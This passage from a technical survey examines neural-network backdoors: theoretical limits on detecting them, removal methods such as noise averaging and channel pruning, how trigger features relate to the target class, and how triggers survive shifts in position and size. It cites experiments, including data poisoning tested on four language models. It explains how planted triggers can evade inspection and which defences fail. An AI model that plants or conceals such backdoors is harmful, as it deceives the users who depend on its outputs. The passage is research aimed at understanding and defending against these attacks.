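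Neural networks can carry out any such circuit, so this result applies in principle to a sufficiently general class of networks. But it requires circuits complex enough to hide a program. The question is open for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size, and a convolutional network with a fixed number of layers is closer to these. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated functions in their proof, though a malicious trainer need not rely on it.

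Sometimes a defender can detect the trigger from how the model computes its output. A decision tree, for example, checks one input variable after another until it reaches a leaf, and a backdoor that changes its output on very few inputs must involve a leaf many steps down. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf 20 or more steps deep at most 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore check how deep a suspicious input goes, which is much faster than learning a new tree.

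A similar check may not work for other functions. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a logical formula with a backdoor that affects one input. When the input is random, every gate in the formula receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so no combination is rare at any gate. The backdoor becomes obvious only when someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form. So although neurons that fire only for a sticker are evidence of a trigger, a network without them could still have one.

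### Testing for an unknown attack

The cryptographic results assume an attacker who controls training. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can only alter the training data. An inspector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether all the training data came from the clean distribution or a share $\pi$ came from another distribution.

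They ask whether one test could work for every clean distribution and every attack, provided that altered and clean examples hardly overlap. Someone who knew both distributions could then recognise most altered examples at sight. The difficulty lies in not knowing the attack. If $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible examples, $\beta$ the permitted overlap and $\alpha$ the permitted error rate, a universal test requires a training set of roughly

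$$N \ge \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples when $|\mathcal{X}|$ is large. This holds even if the inspector has the entire training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. For $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\beta = 0.1\%$, MNIST would need at least $10^{942}$ training images and CIFAR-10 at least $10^{3697}$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

Altered images would be hard to detect if clean images were spread evenly over all possible pixel grids and altered ones came from a small, random and unknown subset of those grids. An altered image would then look like any other, and an inspector could notice something wrong only when the same image turned up twice, as in the birthday problem. Real photographs have far more structure, which the frequency classifier of Zeng and colleagues relied on.

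Each test fails against some combination of data and attack, but this does not mean that one attack defeats every test. Pichler and colleagues say that screening can work in specific scenarios and conclude that a method must assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the example of cats in hats.

### Why poisoned data cannot hide a cryptographic secret

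In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who only alter data and who convey the rule for which inputs count as triggered only through the labels of the training examples. If the attack works, training has learned the rule from those examples, because anyone can now apply it by running the network and checking whether the planted behaviour occurs. A defender who had equally many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could learn the rule by running the same training. Poisoned data therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for any fast algorithm to learn.

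Kaneko tested this on four language models. Both attacker and defender could learn a rule based on a simple secret, but neither did better than chance with a cryptographically hard rule. The proof does not depend on the architecture, so it should also apply to image networks. It does not apply to attackers who edit the weights or optimise the altered images.

This result does not contradict the bound of Pichler and colleagues, because Kaneko's defender already has many triggered examples and knows they are triggered. A user with only clean images has none, and discovering that a backdoor exists is a different task from reconstructing a known one. Still, the result distinguishes the poisoned networks in most experiments from those in the cryptographic proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise expect that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, citing the spectral method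 of Tran and colleagues.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that can't be found. The usual analogy, from the cryptographer Or Zamir, is handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Anyone with enough data could discard the suspect network and train another, so a removal method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than retraining.

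One defence adds random noise to the input many times and averages the network's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. The proof requires the true answer to vary smoothly with the input, but assumes nothing about the network. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and a sticker on a stop sign is already a large change.

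Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid the neighbourhood of the suspicious input. They start from an old method for correcting a faulty program without finding out where it fails. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, one picks a random number $u$ and uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then to add the results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many values of $u$ is almost certainly right.

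For a network, the method assumes that the true labels are close to a linear function of the input and that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. It picks random points on a line with the suspicious input, runs the network on them, and extrapolates from the outputs to predict the answer at the suspicious input. Each point alone looks like an ordinary random input, where an accurate network is usually right. The attacker can't corrupt many such points without lowering clean accuracy, which the user can check.

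The method loses precision. In its basic form, the network's error on typical inputs must be smaller than the final error by a factor of 20 times the number of input values, or about 61,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. If the true labels follow a polynomial of degree two instead of a linear function, the factor in the proof is nearly four trillion. The paper also shows how to clean an entire model when the true labels belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees.

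Whether a photograph shows a cat is not close to any of these functions of its pixels, and photographs are not spread evenly over a convex region. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* therefore describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real networks. The results do establish that a backdoor can be undetectable and still be removable.

### Ordinarily trained convolutional networks

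None of these theorems shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained convolutional network from an inspector who has its weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their white-box results a proof of concept, because in practice gradient descent later changes the weights that their theorems leave random. Whether such a hidden backdoor would survive that training is an open question.

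Lecture slides from MIT list the conditions for one statistical result, including a random first layer that compresses the input. The digit network of Gu and colleagues meets neither part of this condition, because its first layer is trained and expands 784 pixel values into 9,216. Two preprints from May 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, pursue hidden backdoors in more realistic networks. The first does not prove full white-box undetectability and explains that a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

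Proofs therefore show that a backdoor need not leave a detectable trace in some networks, and the same is plausible for others. However, many of the backdoors encountered in practice do leave one. Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded to their stickers, and Ahlers and colleagues could undo seven attacks by subtracting an average shift in the features. But researchers planted nearly all of these backdoors themselves, mostly by altering data and often without trying to hide them. A backdoor that an attacker had hidden successfully would not appear in this evidence. A screening method that finds nothing can at most rule out the kinds of backdoor it can detect.

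## Do trigger features overlap with those of the target class?

The cryptographic results concern inspectors who don't have the trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can use the trigger to test the disputed question of whether the network represents triggered images differently from the target class. There is a separate subspace to find if it does, as in network A, but not if it represents them like the target class, as in network B, where the sticker used the speed-limit feature.

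### How to measure the overlap

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) measured the overlap for eight attacks on CIFAR-10, partly to justify a screening method that assumes little overlap. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

For each target class, they first learned a mask $v$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. They adjusted it so that the network could recognise clean images of the class from the features the mask keeps, but not from those it removes. They then took the feature vector $h(z)$ of a triggered image from another class and the masked vector $v \odot h(x)$ of a clean target-class image, and calculated

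$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h(z)\cdot(v\odot h(x))}{\|h(z)\|\,\|v\odot h(x)\|}\right).$$

The overlap is the average of this number over many pairs of images. The same calculation with clean target-class images in place of the triggered ones provides a baseline.

In the two small networks, the mask for "speed limit" would keep only the second feature, which turns (1, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 0). The overlaps are then:

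| | Overlap with "speed limit" |
|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.32 |
| Stop sign with sticker, network A | 0.27 |
| Stop sign with sticker, network B | 0.86 |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 0.95 |

The overlap in network A is well above zero, even though the trigger has its own feature, because stop signs and speed-limit signs already have something in common. The important quantity is therefore the change in overlap caused by the trigger. The sticker lowers the overlap slightly in network A, because it lengthens the vector without adding to the speed-limit feature, but raises it in network B almost to the level of a real speed-limit sign.

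### The results for eight attacks

The table gives the overlap at four convolutional layers, the last of which is layer 17. In each cell, the first number is for triggered images and the second is the yardstick, except that in the last column the first number is for images from the other classes without the trigger. Yang and colleagues don't state which layer this column is from, but its yardstick values match those of layer 17.

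| Attack | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Faint chessboard | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Single pixel | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Blended patch | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.28 |
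| Label-consistent | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Input-aware | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Bpp | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.26 |

The label-consistent attack alters only images that already belong to the target class. The input-aware attack uses a different pattern for each image, and Bpp reduces the number of colour values across the whole image.

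Yang and colleagues conclude that the overlap is generally smaller in deeper layers, except for the input-aware and Bpp attacks. The raw numbers only partly support this. With warping, the overlap rises until layer 13 and then falls, and with the small patch it falls until layer 13 and then rises. The second number in each cell, the reference value, also changes from layer to layer, so dividing the first number by it gives a clearer pattern. At layer 5 the ratio is at least 0.78 for every attack but Bpp. At layer 17 it is between 0.29 and 0.58 for six attacks, but 0.78 for the input-aware attack and 0.86 for Bpp. Early layers mostly detect edges and colours that all classes share, so it makes sense that triggered images and the target class differ clearly only near the end of the network.

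The last column shows that for six attacks, the trigger lowered the overlap at layer 17 by between 0.01 and 0.07, as in network A. Two attacks behaved more like network B. The input-aware trigger raised the overlap from 0.24 to 0.58 and the Bpp trigger raised it from 0.26 to 0.63, roughly two thirds and four fifths of the way to the yardstick.

In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, the target class was "dog" and the trigger showed part of a dog's face. As the trigger became more visible, the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 for real dogs, so the measure does respond to target-class content. But the rise was uneven, and at one point the overlap dropped from 0.60 to 0.53 although the trigger had become stronger. Differences of 0.07 may therefore be due to chance, and the small decreases for the six attacks are best read as no change. The increases for the other two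 attacks are far too large to be due to chance.

### Why two attacks differ

The difference in architecture does not explain the two exceptions, the input-aware and Bpp attacks. Yang and colleagues used a variant of ResNet-18 for these two and the warping attack, and the standard version for the other five, but the warping attack still had a low overlap at layer 17. The variant probably does explain why the yardstick at layers 9 and 13 is above 0.5 for those three attacks and below 0.4 for the rest, which makes the middle layers hard to compare.

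Yang and colleagues do not explain the two exceptions, and two cases are little to base an explanation on. Variation in the trigger from image to image doesn't seem to be enough to make a network use the target class's features instead of dedicating a feature to the trigger, because the change that warping makes to the pixels also depends on the image.

A backdoor with high overlap can still use features outside the target class. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) calculates, for each class, the shortest single shift of the last feature vector that would move every clean image into that class. The calculation uses only the features of clean images and the output weights. Network B shares both with the honest network, so its shortest shift to "speed limit" has the same length, 1.41. In network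 A, the length is only 0.82 because the shift can use the extra output weight.

In the networks that Iwahana and colleagues trained, the target class had the shortest shift for all six attacks on all three datasets. The input-aware attack gave the most extreme result on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, its shift was 2.92 standard deviations below the average over the classes, close to the minimum of −3 possible with ten classes. The next-lowest class was at −0.15, and the lowest value in a clean network was −1.48. The input-aware attack may therefore both move images towards the target class and open a shortcut to it. This conclusion is tentative because the overlap and the shift come from different networks with different poisoning fractions.

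### When the clusters disappear

Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on latent separability, meaning that altered and clean examples form separate groups in feature space. This is likely when the trigger's features overlap little with those of the target class, but whether the groups are visible depends on the layer and the attack.

*FLARE* (2024) plotted 2,000 training examples at different layers with t-SNE, a technique that draws examples with similar features close together. Some of the attacks gave each class its own target, like the digit network in which a triggered 3 became a 4. When such an attack used a patch as the trigger, altered and clean examples formed separate groups in the shallow and middle layers, but the separation diminished in deeper ones. When the trigger was a warp, the separation was not evident in most layers. Weak separation in the last layers is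 plausible because they have to spread triggered images over all the classes. But t-SNE distorts distances and angles, so a trigger direction can exist even where the plot shows no groups.

Later attacks, including those in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), have reduced the separation between clean and poisoned features. A backdoor can therefore work without this separation, although it is common in backdoored networks.

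### How many channels carry the trigger

If a network represented the trigger in a few channels (feature maps) that it used for nothing else, pruning those channels (setting their output to zero) would remove the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Three older methods try to do this, each with a different guess about which channels to remove. Fine-Pruning, from 2018, removes channels that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network on clean data. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, from 2021, removes those that are most sensitive to deliberately harmful noise. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, from 2022, removes those whose weights could amplify a small change the most. Iwahana and colleagues tested all three on ResNet-18 with six attacks. The average attack success rates, in per cent, were:

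| | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Fine-Pruning | 19.6 | 65.4 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 49.3 | 59.4 | 80.9 |
| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | 29.3 | 52.0 | 1.8 |

TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes. In the one case there where the backdoor was almost completely removed, the attack success rate fell to 1.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 62.2% to 52.6%. On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate of the patch trigger at 100%, so that backdoor did not depend on the idle channels that were pruned. Where Fine-Pruning worked, the retraining may have removed the backdoor, rather than the pruning.

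These methods could also fail because they pick the wrong channels. A more direct approach is to rank channels by their trigger-activated change, the average difference in a channel's activation between triggered and clean images. This measure dates from the 2022 method. In the last feature vector, these differences are the entries of the trigger direction before scaling. Iwahana and colleagues found that their shortest shift closely resembles these differences, and used the shift to choose a fifth of the units to prune. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate only to 46.0%, ranging from 0.3% for the input-aware attack to 87.6% for Lira, an attack with a faint learned pattern. When they instead retrained the network to give the right class even with the whole shift applied, the average rate fell to 2.4%.

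For most of these attacks, the units that respond most strongly carry only part of the trigger. After pruning, ordinary retraining on clean images brought the patch backdoor back to 100%, so the remaining units must have held enough to restore it. Comparing pruning with retraining is not entirely fair, because retraining can change weights unrelated to the shift. On TinyImageNet, pruning did better and left an average of 16.8%.

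This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that fixing a small group of features was usually enough to produce the planted behaviour. A few channels can be sufficient for that behaviour without being necessary, because other channels may also be able to produce it.

In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that each channel serves either the backdoor or the normal task. Their method treats most channels as shared and chooses which channels to prune only from the rest. They compared it with other methods in 288 cases covering eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning fractions. With 100 clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 4.2% for their method, 12.4% for Fine-Pruning and 16.7% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

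The result is consistent with shared channels but doesn't prove that they exist, because Dunnett and colleagues built the sharing into their method. They did this because it is hard to divide a network into two working parts without cutting through some layer completely. The loss of clean accuracy is more informative. The median loss was 6.5% for their method and at most 0.4% for the two older ones, and with only two clean images per class it rose to 17.3%. Removing channels that only the trigger uses should barely reduce clean accuracy, so the loss is what one would expect if the trigger shares its channels with ordinary image content, although the method may simply have removed too much.

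### One direction, many channels

A trigger can have a single direction in feature space even if no channel responds only to the trigger. Suppose a feature vector has 512 channels, which vary independently on clean images with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger shifts the vector by a distance of 10. Each affected channel changes by 3.2 if the shift is divided equally among ten channels, but by only 0.44 if it is divided equally among all 512. When all 512 share the shift, no single channel would look unusual, but the vector would have moved ten standard deviations along the trigger direction.

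The output layer adds up all the channels, so it can use the whole shift. Abad and colleagues express this by splitting the target class's weights into two parts,

$$w_t = \hat w_t + v_t\, d,$$

where $d$ is the trigger direction and $\hat w_t$ is at right angles to it. A shift of length $s$ along $d$ raises the target score by $v_t s$, however many channels share it. If ten channels carry the shift, pruning them removes the entire effect. If all 512 carry it equally, pruning a fifth of them leaves 80% of the effect, which would still have been ample in the interpolation experiment of Abad and colleagues.

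Training only weakly favours concentrating the trigger in a few channels. Rotating the last feature vector and the output weights together leaves every score unchanged, so the scores alone do not favour any particular set of axes. ReLU favours the channel axes because it acts on each channel separately, so some alignment with channels is likely. But a unit can contribute to the backdoor without aligning fully with the trigger. In the model of Seddik and Seddik, a unit's squared response becomes the main route for the backdoor once the unit's overlap with the trigger exceeds $\pi^{1/4}$ of the maximum, which is only 32% for $\pi = 0.01$.

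The clearest demonstration that one direction can control a backdoor comes from vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that exchange information. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* notes that features in these networks need not correspond to single units. The paper removed one direction $r$, scaled to length 1, from the weights by replacing each relevant weight matrix $W$ with $W - r r^\top W$. Across 33 networks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

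This small loss is stronger evidence that the target class doesn't need the trigger direction when the dataset has fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, the target class contributes about 9.5 points of the 95.4% accuracy, and the loss was 1.5 points, so most target-class images must still have been classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one class contributes only about 0.8 points, so the target class could have lost most of its accuracy within the overall loss of 0.6 points. The CIFAR-10 result therefore supports a separate direction, though in a different architecture, while the CIFAR-100 result is compatible with either small network.

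### Which attacks fit which view

The patch, chessboard, single-pixel, blended and label-consistent attacks fit the subspace view, at least in the last convolutional layer, if a subspace need not be a set of dedicated channels. The warping attack also fits this view in that layer when there is a single target class, but not in the middle layers. The input-aware and Bpp attacks fit better with the view that a trigger works through ordinary features, though the input-aware attack also seems to create its own shortcut. These measurements don't test the cryptographic view, because the researchers always had the trigger.

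Nor does a low overlap refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues did not measure rare natural features for comparison. A better test would isolate the trigger's average contribution $t$ from the rest of the image and calculate

$$\frac{\|P t\|^2}{\|t\|^2},$$

where $P$ projects onto the main directions along which clean images vary, including those of the target class. This share is 0 in network A and 1 in network B. Researchers could calculate it at every layer for planted triggers and for rare natural features such as the tennis ball. If planted triggers had consistently lower values, that would support the subspace view. If the two ranges coincided, it would support Khaddaj and colleagues.

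One group should supply the networks and another should analyse them. The analysts should choose the layers and the number of clean directions before seeing any trigger. For a network of unknown origin, they would first have to recover a trigger, for example from images that caused unexplained errors in use.

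## Is tolerance of trigger position and size built in or learned?

A sticker on a real sign can appear anywhere in a photograph and looks larger when the camera is closer. A single trigger direction may be enough to describe the backdoor if the network computes the same trigger features in all these cases. If the features depend on position and size, the trigger subspace needs more directions, and a direction estimated from stickers in one corner could miss stickers elsewhere in the image.

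Dunnett and colleagues claim that BadDet+, their attack on object detectors, is invariant to the trigger's position and size, and they attribute this partly to the networks' architecture. Convolution makes a network partly tolerant of changes in a pattern's position, but not of changes in its size.

### What convolution does with a shifted pattern

Take an image with a single row of nine pixels and a trigger that consists of two neighbouring pixels with the values 3 and 1. A filter with the weights (3, 1) runs along the row. Where it lies exactly over the trigger, its output is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The table shows what happens as the trigger moves to the right:

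| | Trigger at pixel 3 | Trigger at pixel 4 | Trigger at pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 |
| Filter output | 0 3 10 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 10 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 10 3 0 0 |
| Largest value overall | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest value of each pair | 3 10 0 0 | 0 10 3 0 | 0 3 10 0 |
| Every second value | 0 10 0 0 | 0 3 3 0 | 0 0 10 0 |

The filter has the same weights everywhere, so its output moves with the trigger, a property called equivariance. If the network then keeps only the largest value of the whole feature map, the result is 10 in all three cases. This pooling step, not the convolution, provides the invariance. Pooling over pairs gives only approximate invariance. When the trigger moves by one pixel, the 10 stays in the second position, but the values beside it change.

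*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) proves that the sum of the last feature map over all positions is the same wherever a pattern lies, provided that every layer moves its filters one pixel at a time and the pattern does not meet the edge of the image.

### Striding and aliasing

To save computation, most networks move some filters two or more pixels at a time, a step called the stride. In the last row of the table, where the stride is 2, a shift of one pixel reduces the largest value from 10 to 3, and a shift of two pixels restores it. Exact invariance therefore holds only for shifts that are multiples of the stride, and strides multiply from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss give a combined stride of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a deep image classifier, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts is sure to leave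 the result unchanged.

The underlying problem is aliasing, which occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a signal that changes quickly. Blurring the signal first solves this in a purely linear system, but a ReLU can bring the problem back. Azulay and Weiss blur a single bright pixel with the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and keep every second value. This leaves (0, 4, 4, 0) for one position of the pixel and (1, 6, 1, 0) for the next, and both add up to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and then applies a ReLU, the totals are 0 and 1. (They print 6 for the second total, which leaves out the subtraction.)

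They also tested six trained classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs each. When they shrank a photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the predicted class changed in up to about 30% of cases. For ordinary crops, it changed in 5% to 14% of cases in the five networks they tabulate. When they trained classifiers on the features of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions, and this share grew when they used deeper layers. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small, realistic changes of this kind poorly.

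### Borders

A network can also detect position from the edge of the image. Networks usually surround an image with zeros so that the output has the same size as the input. Suppose a filter has the weights (0, 0, 1), so that each output copies the pixel to its right. If only the last pixel of a row is bright, the output is 1 one place to its left. If only the first pixel is bright, the 1 would fall outside the output and is lost. Global pooling then gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the network can tell the two ends of the row apart.

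Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter and global pooling to classify whether a patch was in the top-left or the bottom-right corner. It made no errors, although an invariant network would have performed at chance. They then added black borders of increasing width to test how far this effect reaches. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions with a border of 128 pixels, which exceeds the maximum distance of 112 pixels between any pixel of a standard 224 × 224 image and its nearest edge. Filters trained only on ImageNet also revealed position, and at greater distances from the edge than random filters. Wider padding, which lets every weight of a filter reach every pixel, removes this source of position information.

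These experiments show that networks can use position, but they don't establish that backdoored networks do. Training may encourage a network to use position when the trigger always sits in the same corner. This also applies to object detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which crops its regions from feature maps of the whole image. A region's features can therefore still contain its absolute position, as Kayhan and van Gemert point out.

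Some networks do not pool globally. In Gu and colleagues' digit network, the fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 4 × 4 positions in the last feature maps, so what it learns about a trigger in the bottom right corner does not automatically apply to the other corners.

### Moving only the trigger

Equivariance concerns shifts of the whole image. Moving a sticker from the bottom of a stop sign to the top leaves the sign in place, so the guarantee does not apply directly. Azulay and Weiss extend their proof to parts of an image that move separately, but only if each feature depends on pixels from a single part.

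Deep networks rarely meet this condition. Kayhan and van Gemert note that a late feature can depend on an area several times the size of the input image. Such a feature could respond to a sticker below the word "STOP" and ignore the same sticker above it. So even a network that is perfectly invariant to shifts of the whole image could learn a trigger that works in only one place relative to the object.

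### Size and brightness

Convolution has no comparable property for size. Consider a filter with the weights (−1, 2, −1), which responds to a narrow bright line, followed by a ReLU:

| | Image | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow line | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 0 |
| Line three times as wide | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Line twice as bright | 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 0 0 |

When the line gets wider, the filter responds only to its edges, no longer to its centre, and no shift or stretch turns the old output into the new one. Doubling the line's brightness doubles the output without changing its shape. Some screening methods multiply an image's pixel values by a constant and call this "scaling", but they test tolerance of brightness, which has little to do with how large a trigger looks.

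Many object detectors handle objects of different sizes with a feature pyramid, a set of feature maps that each have half the resolution of the one before. The network detects large objects in the coarse maps and small objects in the fine ones. A common version of Faster R-CNN uses a map with one cell per 16 pixels for an object 224 pixels wide, and a map with one cell per 8 pixels for an object 112 pixels wide. A sticker a tenth as wide as the object is then 1.4 cells wide in both cases.

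A feature pyramid helps when the trigger scales with the object. But its coarse maps come from deeper layers with different filters, so the same sticker may not produce the same features in each map. The network has to learn to make them similar. The pyramid also helps little when the trigger changes size but the object does not.

### Tolerance learned from ordinary images

A network could also learn from its clean training images to tolerate shifts, then apply this tolerance to a trigger it has seen in only one place. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested such transfer with ordinary objects. They trained classifiers on small pictures always placed at the left edge of a black canvas, then tested them on the same pictures elsewhere on the canvas.

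Only one of the five standard networks that started from random weights, DenseNet-121, was consistently accurate at new positions. All the networks did better if they were first trained on ImageNet, even though the new pictures were digits, Japanese characters, clothes and computer-drawn objects. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the random cropping in ImageNet training taught the networks to tolerate shifts. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) likewise found that training on shifted handwritten digits mattered more than the choice of architecture.

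Later training can undo this tolerance. Biscione and Bowers trained networks to at least 95% accuracy on objects all over the canvas, then continued training with the same objects in only one place. When they tested the whole canvas again, accuracy on one dataset had dropped to 79.6%. They attribute the drop to the networks learning to ignore the areas that had become empty.

It is uncertain how far tolerance of shifts extends to triggers. Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in images that resemble their training images, and a trigger is often unlike anything in the clean data. Biscione and Bowers measured whether a network still recognises an object far from its training position, while Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes the answer. The two results are compatible because a network can do fairly well on the first test and still be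 erratic on the second.

### Corollary G.7

The formal argument for BadDet+ appears in Corollary G.7, which follows the proposition about the trigger subspace discussed earlier. It has two conditions:

1. The convolutional part of the network is approximately equivariant to shifts, and its features change in a correspondingly regular way when a pattern changes size.
2. The triggers in the training data appear at random positions and sizes.

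According to the corollary, the trigger's contribution to the feature vector, $t$, is then approximately the same at every position and size, so the attack works at all of them. In the proof, random placement exposes the network to all shifted and resized versions of the trigger, the regular architecture lines up their features, and minimizing the average loss fits one averaged template to them.

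A small example shows what the second condition adds. Suppose a feature map has four cells and the trigger produces a 10 in whichever cell it occupies. If an output layer with a separate weight for each cell is trained with the trigger always in cell 2, it may learn the weights (0, 1, 0, 0), which give a score of 10 for a trigger in cell 2 but 0 for one in cell 4. If it is trained with triggers in every cell, it can learn (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives a score of 10 wherever the trigger appears. The feature map is equivariant in both cases, but only the varied training makes the score invariant.

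If the network pooled globally before the output layer, a single weight learned from cell 2 would work for all four cells. A flexible enough network with no equivariance could learn each position separately, given enough examples. So neither condition is always necessary, and the corollary gives one set of conditions under which tolerance is plausible. The proof is only a sketch, because it does not show that the averaged template fits each version of the trigger well.

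Dunnett and colleagues are inconsistent about the second condition, varied triggers. In Theorem G.8, which sums up their analysis, they state that the attack works across positions and sizes if the network is approximately equivariant, without mentioning varied triggers. Their proof only cites the corollary, which requires them. Someone who read only the theorem would conclude that the backdoor's tolerance comes from the architecture, which the corollary does not support.

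Their experiments also meet the second condition only in part. On COCO, the trigger's size and its position in the photograph varied with the object, but they always placed it at the centre of the object's box. They varied its position on the object only on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs.

### Moved and altered triggers in classifiers

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained two standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, using a black and grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in one corner as the trigger, and then moved the square after training. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its original place and fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels.

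One of the two classifiers was ResNet-34, which ends in global pooling. Its backdoor did not survive the move, so global pooling alone does not make a network indifferent to position. But placing the original trigger in the corner may have made the result more extreme. A filter can learn to respond to a grey square next to the padding at the image's edge, and this combination disappears when the square moves inwards. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of striding.

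Li and colleagues also transformed whole test images, either by mirroring them or by shrinking them by four pixels and adding a black margin in a random place. They compared networks trained with the trigger in one place with networks trained on poisoned images that had undergone random changes of the same two kinds. For ResNet-34, the attack success rates in per cent were:

| Trigger and training | Unchanged | Mirrored | Shrunk |
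|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one place | 100.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Patch, varied | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended pattern, one place | 100.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Blended pattern, varied | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent, one place | 98.7 | 98.8 | 4.8 |
| Label-consistent, varied | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.7 |

The label-consistent trigger is symmetrical, so mirroring does not affect it. In all the other comparisons, the same architecture went from almost complete failure to almost complete success when the training images varied, which is strong evidence that training determines the outcome here. But the tests used the same kinds of change as the training, so they don't show whether the networks would tolerate other kinds. Shrinking the image also moves and blurs the trigger, so the last column does not test size alone.

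In a separate test, Li and colleagues changed only the value of the trigger's grey pixels, which was 128 in training. Lower values sharply reduced the attack success rate, but higher values, up to 255, made little difference. This would be expected if a feature has to exceed some threshold to activate the backdoor. The same reasoning doesn't extend to size, because a larger trigger changes the pattern of filter outputs as well as their strength.

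In their 2023 study of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks to compare five trigger positions and three sizes on four classifiers. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, small triggers worked less well in the middle of the image than in the corners. In TinyImageNet they worked better in the middle, and most triggers placed elsewhere failed. Size had a large effect. In one case on CIFAR-10, enlarging the trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised the attack success rate of a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%.

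Abad and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks sometimes use a trigger's absolute position. Their results are weak evidence for this, because each network had its trigger in the same place during training and testing. The experiments therefore measure how easily a network learns a trigger at a given position, not whether the backdoor still works after the trigger moves. A trigger in the middle of a digit covers part of it, which could explain the difference on MNIST even if the network doesn't use absolute position.

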